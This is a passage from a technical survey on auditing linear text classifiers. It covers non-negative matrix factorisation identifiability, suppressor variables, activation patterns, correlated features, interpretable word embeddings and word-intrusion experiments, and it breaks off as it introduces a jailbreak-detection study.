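Let *Q* be any invertible table such that *HQ* and *Q*⁻¹*F* have no negative entries. These two tables multiply to *HF*, so they fit the texts equally well, and the weights *Q*⁻¹*β* give the same scores as before because (*HQ*)(*Q*⁻¹*β*) = *Hβ*. Some choices of *Q* only rescale or reorder the factors, which doesn't matter once the weights are standardised. Gillis gives an example in which the families themselves change. Four texts over three words have the counts (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1,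 1). One exact solution has three factors of two words each, and the last text loads 0.5 on each factor. Another has three factors of one word each.

The predictions may differ in two cases. If training penalises large weights, the two descriptions no longer lead to the same classifier, because the squared weights add up to 1 for weights of 1 and 0 but to 5/9 for weights of 2/3 and −1/3. Predictions can also differ on texts that one of the sets of factors cannot rebuild. The mixed factors cannot rebuild a text containing *a* once and *b* never, because every non-negative combination of them includes some *b*. The best loadings they can give this text are 0.4 and 0, so it scores 0.4 in the mixed description and 0.67 in the other.

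### Conditions that make the factors unique

*On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) calls a factorisation identifiable when every exact solution is the same except for the order and scale of the factors. Donoho and Stodden proved the first identifiability result, using a property called separability. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) describes their conditions as quite strong.

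For the table of factors, separability means that every factor has at least one anchor word, a word with positive strength in that factor and zero strength in all the others. For the table of loadings, it means that every factor has at least one pure text, which loads on that factor alone. When both hold, the factors are unique. In the two-word example, each description meets only one of these conditions. The mixed factors have pure texts, (2, 1) and (1, 2), but no anchor words. The single-word factors have anchor words but no pure texts, since no text in the collection consists only of *a* or only of *b*. Adding one text of each kind would leave the single-word factors as the only possible description, because the mixed factors could not rebuild those texts.

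Arora and colleagues showed that anchor words also make the factorisation easy to compute. A tag like "(Reuters)" would nearly be an anchor word for a factor of newswire style. Each column of *X* records how often one word occurs in each text. An anchor word belongs to a single factor, so its column is a multiple of that factor's loadings, and the auditor could read the loadings straight from the table. Every other column is a non-negative mixture of the anchor columns, so an algorithm only has to find the columns that are not mixtures of others. Gillis notes that this takes polynomial time, even with some noise.

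Assuming that anchor words exist does not guarantee that they do. In the two-word example, the method would return the single-word factors with zero error even if the texts had come from the mixed ones. Minimum-volume NMF, the subject of *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025), gives the opposite answer because it selects the factors that enclose the texts most tightly. After each factor's strengths are scaled to add up to 1, the mixed factors are (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), which are much closer together than (1, 0) and (0, 1), so this rule selects the mixed factors. Sparsity, which Gillis names as the most popular extra assumption, can give either answer. Favouring zeros among the word strengths selects the single-word factors, while favouring zeros among the loadings selects the mixed ones. An audit that uses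 any such rule should name it, because the rule can determine which families appear.

Real text is unlikely to be fully separable. According to *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022), most data sets do not satisfy separability for both tables. The sufficiently scattered condition is weaker, but it still guarantees a unique exact solution if both tables meet it and the number of factors equals the rank of *X* (the number of linearly independent rows).

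To state the condition for words, list each word's strengths in the *r* factors and call this its profile. Non-negative combinations of the profiles must be able to produce every non-negative list *v* that satisfies

*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *vᵣ* ≥ √(*r* − 1) × ‖*v*‖,

where ‖*v*‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. (A second clause rules out borderline cases.) With three factors the multiplier is about 1.41. The profile of an anchor word, (1, 0, 0), has a sum of 1 and a length of 1, so it fails the inequality, and the words need not be able to produce it. For this reason the condition can hold without anchor words. Six words are enough if there is one for each ordered pair of factors, with the profiles (3, 1, 0), (3, 0, 1), (1, 3, 0) and so on. The ratio of 3 to 1 could be smaller, but it has to exceed 2 to 1.

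In Gillis's example, the two-word factors give the words the profiles (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The list (3, 1, 1) satisfies the inequality, but building it from these profiles would take 1.5 of the second, 1.5 of the third and −0.5 of the first. Negative amounts are not allowed, so the condition fails, as it must when there are two solutions. With only two factors, the multiplier is 1 and every non-negative list satisfies the inequality. The words must then include anchors even under the weaker condition.

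The full condition is hard to verify on a large table, but an auditor can easily check one consequence of it, that each factor has some words with zero strength and some texts with zero loading. These zeros are needed because, as *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains, the profiles must touch every face of the non-negative region. A factor that is present in every text, such as one made of function words, fails this check. Part of another factor can be moved into it, or part of it into another factor, without changing the fit.

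More texts can help. *Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (2020) notes that a table with more rows is more likely to meet the condition, at least approximately, if its rows come from a suitable continuous distribution. A thousand more articles from the same template would add little, because their mix of loadings would be much the same. The auditor should instead look for texts in which the suspected families occur separately.

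These theorems apply to exact factorisations, and no table of real word counts has an exact factorisation with a few dozen factors. They explain why a set of families may be unstable and what kind of text would help, but they don't guarantee the output of a particular run. An audit doesn't need every factor to be unique, but it does need the factors near the top of the ranking to be stable. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* studies the case where some factors can be unique when others are not.

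### Rank and random starts

The rank of a noisy table is usually as large as the table allows, so it is not a guide to the number of families. Reconstruction error is not much help either. The best possible error never rises as factors are added, because an extra factor can always be left empty.

Classification accuracy also doesn't settle how many factors to use. *Semi-orthogonal Non-negative Matrix Factorization with an Application in Text Mining* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used nurses' notes to predict whether emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. On 5,220 notes about patients with an altered level of consciousness, a linear classifier with an L1 penalty was 73.96% accurate when it used the words directly. With features from ordinary NMF, accuracy was 72.60% for 10 factors, 73.57% for 50, 74.35% for 100 and 74.53% for 150. The reconstruction error continued to fall as factors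 were added, from 0.138 to 0.107. An auditor could use these figures to defend either 100 or 150 factors, although the word lists might look quite different.

Two runs from different random starts on the same table may differ because several solutions fit equally well, because one run ended in a poor local solution, or because the solver stopped too early. Comparing the reconstruction errors helps to distinguish these cases. If the errors are practically equal but the families differ, the texts don't determine the families, and more computing won't help. If one error is clearly higher, the auditor should discard that run or let it continue.

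Stopping multiplicative updates too early can leave a large error. Li and colleagues built 500 by 500 tables from known non-negative factors, added noise and tried to recover the factors. With 50 factors, multiplicative updates still had an average squared error of 1.54 after 500 iterations, while their own method, which allows negative word strengths, reached 0.075. A good non-negative solution existed, since they had built the tables from one. They started the updates from a singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that gives the same starting values every time, which makes a run repeatable but doesn't make the result correct or unique.

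To compare two runs, an auditor can rescale every factor to length one and pair factors across the runs to maximise total similarity. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for factors with the same proportions and 0 for factors with no words in common. Factors can be very similar and still have different weights. In the two-word example, (2, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.89, as do (1, 2) and (0, 1), yet the weight on the second pair is 0 in one description and −1/3 in the other. The auditor should therefore compare the signs and ranks of the standardised weights as well as the word lists.

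Agreement between random seeds is necessary for uniqueness but does not prove it, because a solver may be biased towards one kind of solution and return it every time. Repeating the factorisation on random subsets of the texts is a stricter test because it also changes which texts determine each factor.

### A large weight on a dimension unrelated to the label

A weight can mislead even when the factors are unique and the solver has found them. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the problem for recordings of brain activity, but the mathematics applies to any linear classifier.

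Let *z* be the signal that determines the label and *d* a disturbance unrelated to it. The classifier has two inputs:

*x*₁ = *z* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*.

In text, *x*₁ might be the loading on an apology family, since apologies are more common in refusals and also in replies written in a courteous style. The second input, *x*₂, might be the loading on a courtesy family ("please", "thank", "kindly") that is equally common in refusals and other replies. The best classifier has weights (1, −1), because *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *z*. Courtesy by itself does not predict the label, but an auditor who read the weights as evidence about refusals would conclude that courtesy indicates compliance as strongly as apology indicates refusal. Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor variable.

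Standardising the weights doesn't solve this. If *z* has a variance of 1 and *d* a variance of 4, the inputs have standard deviations of 2.24 and 2, so the standardised weights are 2.24 and −2. A suppressor can also have a positive weight. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the second input has a correlation of only 0.04 with the label, but the best classifier gives it a positive weight twice that of the informative input. The two inputs are negatively correlated within each class, so the classifier has to add them to cancel the disturbance.

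*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a general formula. If *x*₁ = *a*₁*z* + *d*₁*ρ* and *x*₂ = *d*₂*ρ*, where *ρ* is the disturbance, the weights that recover *z* are 1/*a*₁ and −*d*₁/(*a*₁*d*₂). The paper's medical example is a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A classifier given the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose the disease more accurately, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes.

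The size of the problem depends on how strongly the dimensions are correlated. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the best weights for two inputs whose disturbances have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and a correlation of *c*. The ratio of the suppressor's weight to the other weight is −*cs*₁/*s*₂, so the suppressor gets no weight when *c* = 0. Word families in the same collection are often correlated because one style of writing uses several of them, so an auditor should expect some suppression but can't assume that it dominates the ranking.

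### What a pattern answers and what a weight answers

Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into what they call an activation pattern. For a classifier with a single score *s*, the formula is

pattern = Σ*β* / Var(*s*),

where Σ is the table of covariances between the input dimensions. With variances of 1 for *z* and 4 for *d*, *x*₁ has a variance of 5, *x*₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying by the weights (1, −1) gives

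5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1 and 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0.

The score equals *z*, so its variance is 1. The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly links the signal to the first input only.

Each entry of the pattern is the covariance of one dimension with the score, divided by the variance of the score. This is the slope from regressing the dimension on the score, so it gives the average rise in the dimension when the score rises by one point. A weight gives the change in the score when the dimension rises by one unit *and every other dimension stays fixed*. The pattern and the weights are proportional only if the dimensions are standardised and uncorrelated.

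For NMF loadings, the pattern's entries depend on the arbitrary scale of the factors, so it is better to report the correlation between each loading and the score, which doesn't depend on that scale. In the example, the correlations are 0.45 and 0.

Haufe and colleagues tested how well weights and patterns recover a known signal in 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 samples and 64 input dimensions. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and random noise 30%. The weights of a logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. The converted patterns had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. All three sets of weights were large in a region that contained the distractor but no signal, so penalties reduced the problem without removing it. The simulated data favoured the method because they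 followed the linear model that the conversion assumes. Word loadings contain many zeros and may not follow that model so well.

A pattern can mislead in the opposite direction, by including a dimension that the classifier does not use. A third dimension might rise with *z* but have a weight of zero, such as text length when refusals happen to be long. Its covariance with the score is still not zero, so it appears in the pattern. An auditor who treated the pattern as a list of the dimensions in use would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on length.

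Researchers disagree about what makes a dimension important. Wilming and colleagues count a dimension as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By this standard they fault several popular methods, including permutation importance, which shuffles one dimension's values across the data and measures how much worse the predictions become. Shuffling a suppressor does make predictions worse, because the classifier can no longer subtract the disturbance. That result is correct for an auditor who wants to know what the classifier relies on. The classifier depends on courtesy words, and it will make errors on texts in which courtesy and apology no longer occur together. But the auditor would be wrong to describe courtesy as a sign of compliance.

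The auditor should therefore print each dimension's correlation with the score beside its standardised weight. A dimension with a large weight and almost no correlation is probably a suppressor, and the auditor can look for the correlated family it corrects. A dimension with a large correlation and almost no weight probably occurs alongside something the classifier uses. If the weight and correlation have different signs, a name like "refusal words" would be wrong for the family, even if its weight is positive.

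The pattern may add little to an audit of the linear classifier itself. Haufe and colleagues show that for ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each dimension and the label, which anyone can compute without training a classifier. This proportionality is not exact for logistic regression or penalised training, but a pattern close to the label covariances mostly describes the dataset.

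*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends patterns to methods such as LIME that fit a linear surrogate around one input. It computes the pattern from the surrogate's output, because using the true label would explain the task instead of the model. In its toy example, *x*₁ = *z*₁ + *d*, *x*₂ = *z*₂ − *d* and *x*₃ = *d*, and the class depends on whether *z*₁ and *z*₂ have the same sign. For an input of (2, 1, 0), the local weights are proportional to (1, 2, 1), so the pure disturbance *x*₃ gets as much credit as *x*₁. The local pattern is proportional to (1, 2, 0). The benchmarks consist of images, so they don't show whether the method helps with text.

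### Correlated dimensions and penalties

If two dimensions carry the same information, the data cannot determine how to divide the weight between them. Suppose two standardised dimensions are identical and their weights must add up to 2. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.5) all give the same score. An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights, which gives 4, 2 and 2.5, so the equal split has the lowest penalty. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values, which gives 2 in all three cases, so the split depends on details of the solver.

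Exact copies are rare, so this example uses two correlated dimensions. The first, *x*₁, is standardised and determines the target exactly, as *y* = 2*x*₁. The second has a correlation of 0.9 with the first and no other connection to the target. For simplicity, training minimises half the mean squared error plus the penalty.

| Training | Weight on *x*₁ | Weight on *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 | 0 |
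| L2 penalty, 0.5 × (β₁² + β₂²) | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| L1 penalty, 0.5 × (\|β₁\| + \|β₂\|) | 1.5 | 0 |

The L2 penalty gives *x*₂ three quarters as much weight as *x*₁, although *x*₂ adds nothing. The L1 penalty correctly leaves *x*₂ out, but only because *x*₁ is clearly the better of the two. If both were equally noisy versions of the target, chance variation in the sample would decide which got more weight, and a strong enough penalty could remove the other from the list. In every row of the table, *x*₂ has a correlation of at least 0.9 with the score, so the correlations would reveal a factor that L1 had dropped.

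Sharing weight among correlated factors can also push a shortcut down the ranking. If NMF spreads an agency's house style over five nearly identical factors, a total weight of 2 becomes 0.4 on each, and a genuine factor with a weight of 0.5 ranks above all five. To correct this, the auditor can group strongly correlated factors, add up their contributions *βₐHᵢₐ* for each text and take the standard deviation of the sum, which is 2 for these five factors. With an L1 penalty, the auditor can instead retrain the classifier on many random subsets and count how often it keeps each factor. The report should list two factors that repeatedly replace one another as a single finding.

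A different factorisation does not necessarily solve the problem of correlated features. Li and colleagues required their factors to be orthogonal and suggest that this removes the problem. Two factors are orthogonal if the products of their word strengths add up to zero. On the notes about altered consciousness, their method was 75.24% accurate with 150 factors, compared with 74.53% for ordinary NMF. But orthogonal factors can still have correlated loadings. For example, an apology family and an instruction family may share no words, but their loadings will rise and fall together if the same writers use both. Li and colleagues' method also allows negative strengths, so a reader has to interpret both ends of each factor's word list. One topic from notes on suspected strokes has "left", "side" and "arm" at one end and "deny", "note" and "right" at the other.

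### From a factor's weight to single words

Auditors can avoid some of these ambiguities by examining how each word affects the score. For averaged word vectors they can calculate this exactly, because the score is the constant plus the average of the words' effective weights *u_w*. If the vectors are (0.9, 0) for "sorry", (0.1, 0.8) for "step" and (0, 0.7) for "first", classifier weights of 1.5 and −1.0 give the words effective weights of 1.35, −0.65 and −0.7. Before adding the constant, a text with "sorry" twice and the other words once scores (1.35 + 1.35 − 0.65 − 0.7)/4 = 0.34. Applying the classifier weights to the text's average vector, (0.475, 0.375), gives the same result, 1.5 × 0.475 − 1.0 × 0.375.

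These word weights are the same for every equivalent set of dimensions. Replacing *A* by *AQ* and *β* by *Q*⁻¹*β* changes every family but not *Aβ*, the list of word weights. If two runs produce different families but the same word weights, they are two descriptions of the same classifier.

A word's effective weight is its share of the score, but not exactly the effect of adding the word, because a new word also makes the text longer and dilutes all the others. Adding a word with an effective weight of 0.2 would lower the score of the text above, because 0.2 is less than the current average of 0.34.

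The calculation is also exact if the loadings are fixed linear combinations of the word counts. Li and colleagues computed their features this way, multiplying each note's word values by each factor's word strengths and adding the products.

Loadings that come from non-negative least squares are different. Suppose that only the factors in a set *S* have positive loadings in a text. Within that set the loadings are linear in the counts, and the word weights are

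*u* = *F_S*ᵀ(*F_SF_S*ᵀ)⁻¹*β_S*,

where *F_S* and *β_S* contain only the rows and weights for those factors. But as the counts change, a loading can reach zero or rise above it. The set then changes, and the word weights change with it.

In the two-word example with the mixed factors, the weights of *a* and *b* are 2/3 and −1/3 when both loadings are positive. If *a* occurs more than twice as often as *b*, the second loading is zero and the weights become 0.4 and 0.2. A text that contains *a* four times and *b* never has a score of 1.6. Adding *b* one occurrence at a time changes the score to 1.8, 2.0, 1.67 and 1.33. No single weight for *b* can describe this effect, since the word first raises the score and then lowers it.

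The correct way to find a word's effect on the score is to change the text, compute its loadings again and compare the scores. Multiplying each factor's word strengths by its weight and adding up the results, as one would for averaged vectors, can mislead. Here that gives 2 for *a* and 1 for *b*, which wrongly suggests that *b* always raises the score.

Classifier weights on NMF loadings can be converted exactly into word weights in one case, when no two factors share a word. Each loading then depends only on the words of its own factor, and the non-negativity constraint has no effect. For the refusal classifier with the factors (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2) and weights of 1.5 and −1.0, the word weights are 0.6 for "sorry", 0.3 for "unfortunately", −0.2 for "step" and −0.4 for "first". The text with counts (6, 3, 0, 0) scores 6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.3 = 4.5, the same as when calculated from the loadings.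 Real factors nearly always overlap, so the conversion is a useful approximation only when the overlap is small.

### Assumptions to test

The assumptions behind a ranked list of word families can fail independently, so each needs its own test.

| Assumption | Test |
|---|---|
| The factors describe the texts. | Compute the unexplained share of the squared counts for each held-out text, and read the texts with the highest values. |
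| The solver has finished. | Run it for longer and from several starts. The lowest errors should be nearly equal. |
| The texts determine the families. | Match factors between runs with equal error and between random subsets of the texts. Check that each top factor has words with zero strength and texts with zero loading. |
| The number of factors doesn't decide the result. | Repeat the audit with several numbers of factors, and follow each top family as it splits or merges. |
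| The scale of a factor doesn't affect its rank. | Standardise the loadings before training. |
| A large weight means that the family goes with the predicted class. | Compute the correlation of each loading with the score. Look for correlations near zero or with the opposite sign. |
| Correlated factors don't hide a cue or divide its weight. | List pairs of strongly correlated loadings, measure the combined contribution of each group, and retrain on random subsets. |
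| The words in a family move the score in the direction of its weight. | For averaged vectors, calculate the effective word weights. For NMF, add or delete words in real texts and compute the loadings again. |
| A surrogate's weights describe the opaque classifier. | Measure agreement on held-out texts, including texts in which the suspected cues occur separately. |

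## Experiments with interpretable word embeddings

A word family can be stable and correctly weighted but still make no sense to a reader. Only experiments with people can show whether they understand it. Most such experiments come from research on word embeddings, where each dimension has a ranked list of words, as an NMF factor does.

### The word intrusion test

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced the standard experiment for testing whether people can make sense of topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of ranked word lists. Raters see a few of the strongest words from one list, shuffled together with a word that ranks low on it, and have to pick the word that doesn't belong. They can spot it easily if the strong words form a recognisable group, and otherwise have to guess. The paper also found that models that predict unseen text better can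 have less meaningful topics, so an auditor can't assume that the factorisation with the best fit is the easiest to read.

Murphy and colleagues give an example of a word intrusion test from their non-negative sparse embedding: "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony", "quickly", "toilet". The intruder is "quickly", which a rater guessing at random would pick one time in six. Later studies show raters four words that score highly on a dimension and one intruder, which raises the chance level to one in five. The chance level changes again if a study takes the majority vote of three raters. If all three guess among five words, at least two pick the intruder 10.4% of the time, and all three pick different words 48% of the time. The chance level is therefore 20% if the study breaks these three-way splits at random and about 10% if it counts them as failures.

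The intruder usually has to rank in the bottom half of the dimension under test and in the top tenth of some other dimension, so that it isn't simply an obscure word. Raters can still use grammar to find it. For example, a rater could pick "quickly" from a list of nouns for parts of a house because it is the only adverb, without noticing what the nouns have in common. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) includes the item "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine", "identity". The intruder, "identity", is the only word that can't be an adjective, and it is hard to say what concept the other four share.

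### Four embeddings and their scores

Murphy and colleagues compared their non-negative embedding with singular value decomposition, whose dimensions mix positive and negative values. They paid three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge each item, and took the majority vote. The top words on the strongest dimension for "pear" are "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search" in the singular value decomposition, but "raspberry", "peach", "pear", "mango" and "melon" in the non-negative embedding.

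Faruqui and colleagues convert existing dense vectors into longer, sparser ones. They minimise the same kind of error and sparsity penalty as Murphy and colleagues, but they allow negative values in the new vectors and also penalise large entries in the table that converts the new vectors back into the old ones. With GloVe, a widely used set of dense vectors, 300 dimensions become 3,000, and 91% of the entries in the new vectors are zero. Each dense vector is thus approximately a weighted sum of a small fraction of the 3,000 directions in that table. Three judges each answered 100 items for the dense vectors and 100 for the sparse ones, all drawn from the dimensions with the highest variance.

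Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, also start from dense vectors but use an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. They add noise to the input. The hidden layer has 1,000 units with values between 0 and 1. One penalty applies to units whose average value is too high. Another is the sum of *z*(1 − *z*) over all the units' values *z*. This sum is zero only if every value is exactly 0 or 1, so the penalty pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The hidden values become the new word vector.

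*Word2Sense* (Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya, 2019) returns to co-occurrence counts. It treats all the words found near a given word as one document and fits a topic model to these documents. Each dimension is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, called a sense. The method extracts 3,000 senses, merges near-duplicates to leave 2,250, and keeps only the 75 largest values for each word. Thirty judges took part in the intrusion test, with three judging each item.

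The table gives the percentage of intruders that raters found. The last two studies tested 300 randomly chosen dimensions, and Murphy and colleagues did the same for the 1,000-dimensional embedding.

| Study | Words shown | Dense vectors | Faruqui's method | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, 50 dimensions | 6 | 44 | – | 72 |
| Murphy and colleagues, 300 dimensions | 6 | 46.33 | – | 92.33 |
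| Murphy and colleagues, 1,000 dimensions | 6 | 27.67 | – | 85.67 |
| Faruqui and colleagues | 5 | 57 | 71 | 71 |
| Subramanian and colleagues, from GloVe | 5 | 22.97 | 28.18 | 68.35 |
| Subramanian and colleagues, from word2vec | 5 | 26.08 | 41.75 | 74.83 |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | 5 | – | – | 75.3 |

In every study that tested both sparse and dense dimensions, raters did better with the sparse ones, usually by a wide margin. Scores in different rows are not comparable. Faruqui's method scored 71% in its inventors' test, 28% or 42% in the test by Subramanian and colleagues, and 77% in a later study. Choosing dimensions by variance may favour the readable ones, and Subramanian and colleagues gave the method 1,000 dimensions instead of 3,000. They also tuned SPINE with an automatic score for the coherence of word lists, whereas Faruqui and colleagues had tuned their settings on word similarity,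 so the comparison favours SPINE.

Panigrahi and colleagues describe Word2Sense as competitive with SPINE because their scores, 75.3% and 74.8%, are close. But they took the SPINE score from the earlier paper, so the two scores come from different raters. They also counted three-way splits as failures, whereas Subramanian and colleagues had picked one of the three answers at random. These differences in method make the half-point gap meaningless.

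Murphy and colleagues' results show a trade-off between interpretability and performance. Raters did best with 300 dimensions, but the embedding needed at least 1,000 to match human judgements of word similarity well. Subramanian and colleagues also found a trade-off, but in the opposite direction. With 2,000 or more dimensions, their word lists became more coherent, but performance on other tasks fell severely. They point out that an embedding with one dimension for every word in the vocabulary would be highly interpretable. However, such an embedding would not help an auditor who wants words grouped.

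### What readable dimensions cost in accuracy

Three of these studies also classified texts by averaging the vectors of the words in each text, as an auditor would, and training a classifier on the averages. The table shows accuracy with dense vectors, then with the study's sparse vectors. The sentiment task is to sort sentences from film reviews into positive and negative, and the question task is to sort questions by the type of answer required, such as a person, a place or a number.

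| Study | Dense vectors | Sentiment | Question type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | GloVe | 77.7 → 81.4 | 76.2 → 81.5 |
| Faruqui and colleagues | word2vec | 81.5 → 82.7 | 77.8 → 81.2 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | 71.4 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 88.2 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec | 73.5 → 72.7 | 88.4 → 92.4 |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | word2vec | 81.2 → 81.5 | 96.9 → 97.0 |

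On these tasks, making the dimensions readable barely lowers performance and often improves it, probably because the sparse vectors are longer and give the classifier more weights to set. Faruqui and colleagues provide some evidence for this explanation. Across all their tasks and four sets of dense vectors, the average score rose from 71.0 to 75.2 with the long sparse vectors, but fell to 69.8 and 69.0 with two other sparse methods that kept the original length. Performance with GloVe also rose steadily as they lengthened the vectors to ten times their original size, then began to decline.

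Only Faruqui and colleagues used logistic regression throughout. The other two studies picked the best of three classifiers for each task, and one of the three was a random forest, which has no list of weights to read. Higher accuracy can also come from a shortcut that an audit should catch. All three studies included the task of telling newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. Ribeiro and colleagues had found that a classifier for this task relied on message headers. With GloVe vectors, Faruqui and colleagues improved accuracy on it from 86.7% to 88.8%. If the headers were still in their texts, part of the improvement could be better use of the same shortcut. None of the three studies reports which dimensions had large weights, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures whether this happened.

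### Word Equations

In *Word Equations*, Templeton (2021) read the weights. The method names every dimension in advance, so nobody has to come up with a name from a list of words. It starts from 300-dimensional FastText vectors for the 30,000 most frequent words, then chooses 3,000 words to serve as dimensions from the about 11,000 uncapitalised nouns, verbs and adjectives among them. At each step, the algorithm adds the candidate with the highest average similarity to the whole vocabulary, after a discount for similarity to words it has already chosen.

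The dense vector of a plural noun contains something of plural nouns in general, so every named word would also represent some grammar. Templeton therefore adds 11 grammatical dimensions. One represents what is common to very frequent words, one capitalisation and six parts of speech. The last three represent the change from singular to plural, from present tense to participle and from present to past tense. Templeton builds the noun dimension, for example, by averaging the vectors of all nouns, and the plural dimension by averaging the vector differences within about 50 pairs of singular and plural words. Templeton then uses a standard procedure to make the 11 directions orthogonal and subtracts them from the 3,000 named vectors. Half of those vectors lose less than 20% of their length, and none loses more than half.

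To encode a word, the method first measures how far its dense vector extends along each grammatical direction and removes that part. For the remainder *v*, it finds the vector *s* that minimises

‖*v* − *sB*‖² + *α*‖*s*‖₁,

where the rows of *B* are the vectors of the 3,000 named words. This is sparse coding, as in the work of Faruqui and colleagues, except that they also learned the table of directions, and Templeton takes it from real words. The result reads like an equation. Apart from its grammatical terms, "carbon" is 0.79 of "nitrogen", 0.3 of "fossil", 0.13 of "wood", 0.11 of "global" and smaller amounts of other words. Negative amounts are possible, unlike in NMF. "Tornado" is 0.72 of "hurricane" and 0.28 of "typhoon", but also 0.23 of "tractor" and −0.097 of "opium".

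Templeton trained logistic regressions on sums of these vectors to classify 50,000 IMDB film reviews as positive or negative and to sort questions from the TREC collection into six types. A third test used analogies. In a good dense embedding, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", and the score is the percentage of such analogies solved using the vectors. The rebuilt vectors in the table are the products *sB* with the grammatical part restored, so they show how much of the original vector the sparse code has kept.

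| Vectors | Non-zero entries per word | IMDB | TREC | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FastText | 300 | 85.35 | 84.2 | 88 |
| Faruqui's method | 136 | 85.54 | 84.4 | 65 |
| Word Equations, *α* = 0.1 | 127 | 87.51 | 86.2 | 50 |
| Rebuilt from these | 300 | 85.08 | 81.4 | 83 |
| Word Equations, *α* = 0.35 | 20 | 86.46 | 84.0 | 20 |
| Rebuilt from these | 300 | 83.00 | 75.8 | 33 |

With *α* = 0.1, the sparse vectors beat the dense ones on both classification tasks. The TREC result is weak evidence, since a two-point gain on the standard 500-question test set is only ten questions. The IMDB gain is more convincing, and the rebuilt vectors help explain it. A rebuilt vector is a fixed linear function of the sparse one, so a linear classifier on sparse vectors can reproduce any linear classifier on rebuilt vectors, and it has about ten times as many weights to improve on it. The experiments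 don't include the comparison an auditor would most want, which is with a classifier trained on plain word counts.

The analogy scores fall from 88% to 50%, and to 20% with the sparser vectors. Lost information explains little of the drop at *α* = 0.1, because the rebuilt vectors still solve 83% of the puzzles. Most of that drop comes from the sparse code itself. Templeton concedes that it can give very different vectors to words whose dense vectors are similar. This weakens one advantage of using embeddings in an audit. If two near-synonyms load on different named dimensions, the classifier's reliance on them appears as two moderate weights instead of one large one.

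### The dimension called "shall"

The IMDB classifier's largest weights are on the embedding dimensions for "dreadful" (−157), "horrible" (−153), "fabulous" (+150), "dull" (−140), "dreary" (−132), "worsen" (−107) and "ridiculous" (−105). The dimensions that follow are for similar words until 24th place, where the dimension for "shall" has a weight of +74.

The dimension's name suggests a statement about the future or an obligation, neither of which has an obvious connection with liking a film. Templeton then looked up the five words with the highest values on the dimension and found "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby". Templeton interprets the dimension as marking a formal and somewhat archaic tone, which is unlikely in a negative comment on the internet. An auditor who had trusted the name would have dismissed the weight as noise or invented an explanation involving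 the future tense. The dimension may indicate a shortcut, since a formal style does not make a review positive.

In a similar case, the classifier for questions about people gives its largest weight, −77, to "wonder". Templeton inspected the data and found that this dimension helps to encode "how" and "why" but not "who". The negative weight therefore makes sense, because questions that begin with "how" or "why" seldom ask for a person. The odd name probably results from the method. Templeton restricted the names to nouns, verbs and adjectives, so the question words had no dimension of their own and the sparse code had to express them through other dimensions. Templeton regards the behaviour as likely noise, but the classifier gives the dimension more weight than "poet" (+51) or "songwriter" (+49).

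A dimension's top words are better evidence of what it measures than its name, but they are not enough either. Templeton's five words come from the embedding's whole vocabulary, and film reviewers may hardly ever write "hereby". Suppose "hereby" has a strength of 0.8 on the dimension and occurs 10 times in the reviews, while "must" has a strength of 0.05 and occurs 10,000 times. "Hereby" contributes 8 to the dimension's total over the collection and "must" contributes 500. An auditor who reads only the strongest words would miss "must". Multiplying each word's strength by its frequency in the audited texts gives a second list, which shows what the dimension measures in that collection.

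Templeton did not test the reading of "shall" as a marker of tone. Plot summaries, reviews of costume dramas or quotations from scripts might also produce high values, and reading the highest-scoring reviews would help to tell these apart. The weight might also correct for another dimension, as a suppressor variable does. The published weights are not standardised. Templeton notes that they are large because the dimensions have small values, and a ranking by standardised weight could put "shall" well above or below 24th place.

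### Raw word weights in a jailbreak detector

A classifier that uses plain word weights can give similarly surprising results. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, trained a logistic regression on tf-idf values to recognise successful jailbreaks, in which a prompt leads a language model to give a harmful answer that its safety training should prevent. The detector's only input is the answer. One might expect its largest weights to be on words for weapons, drugs or fraud.

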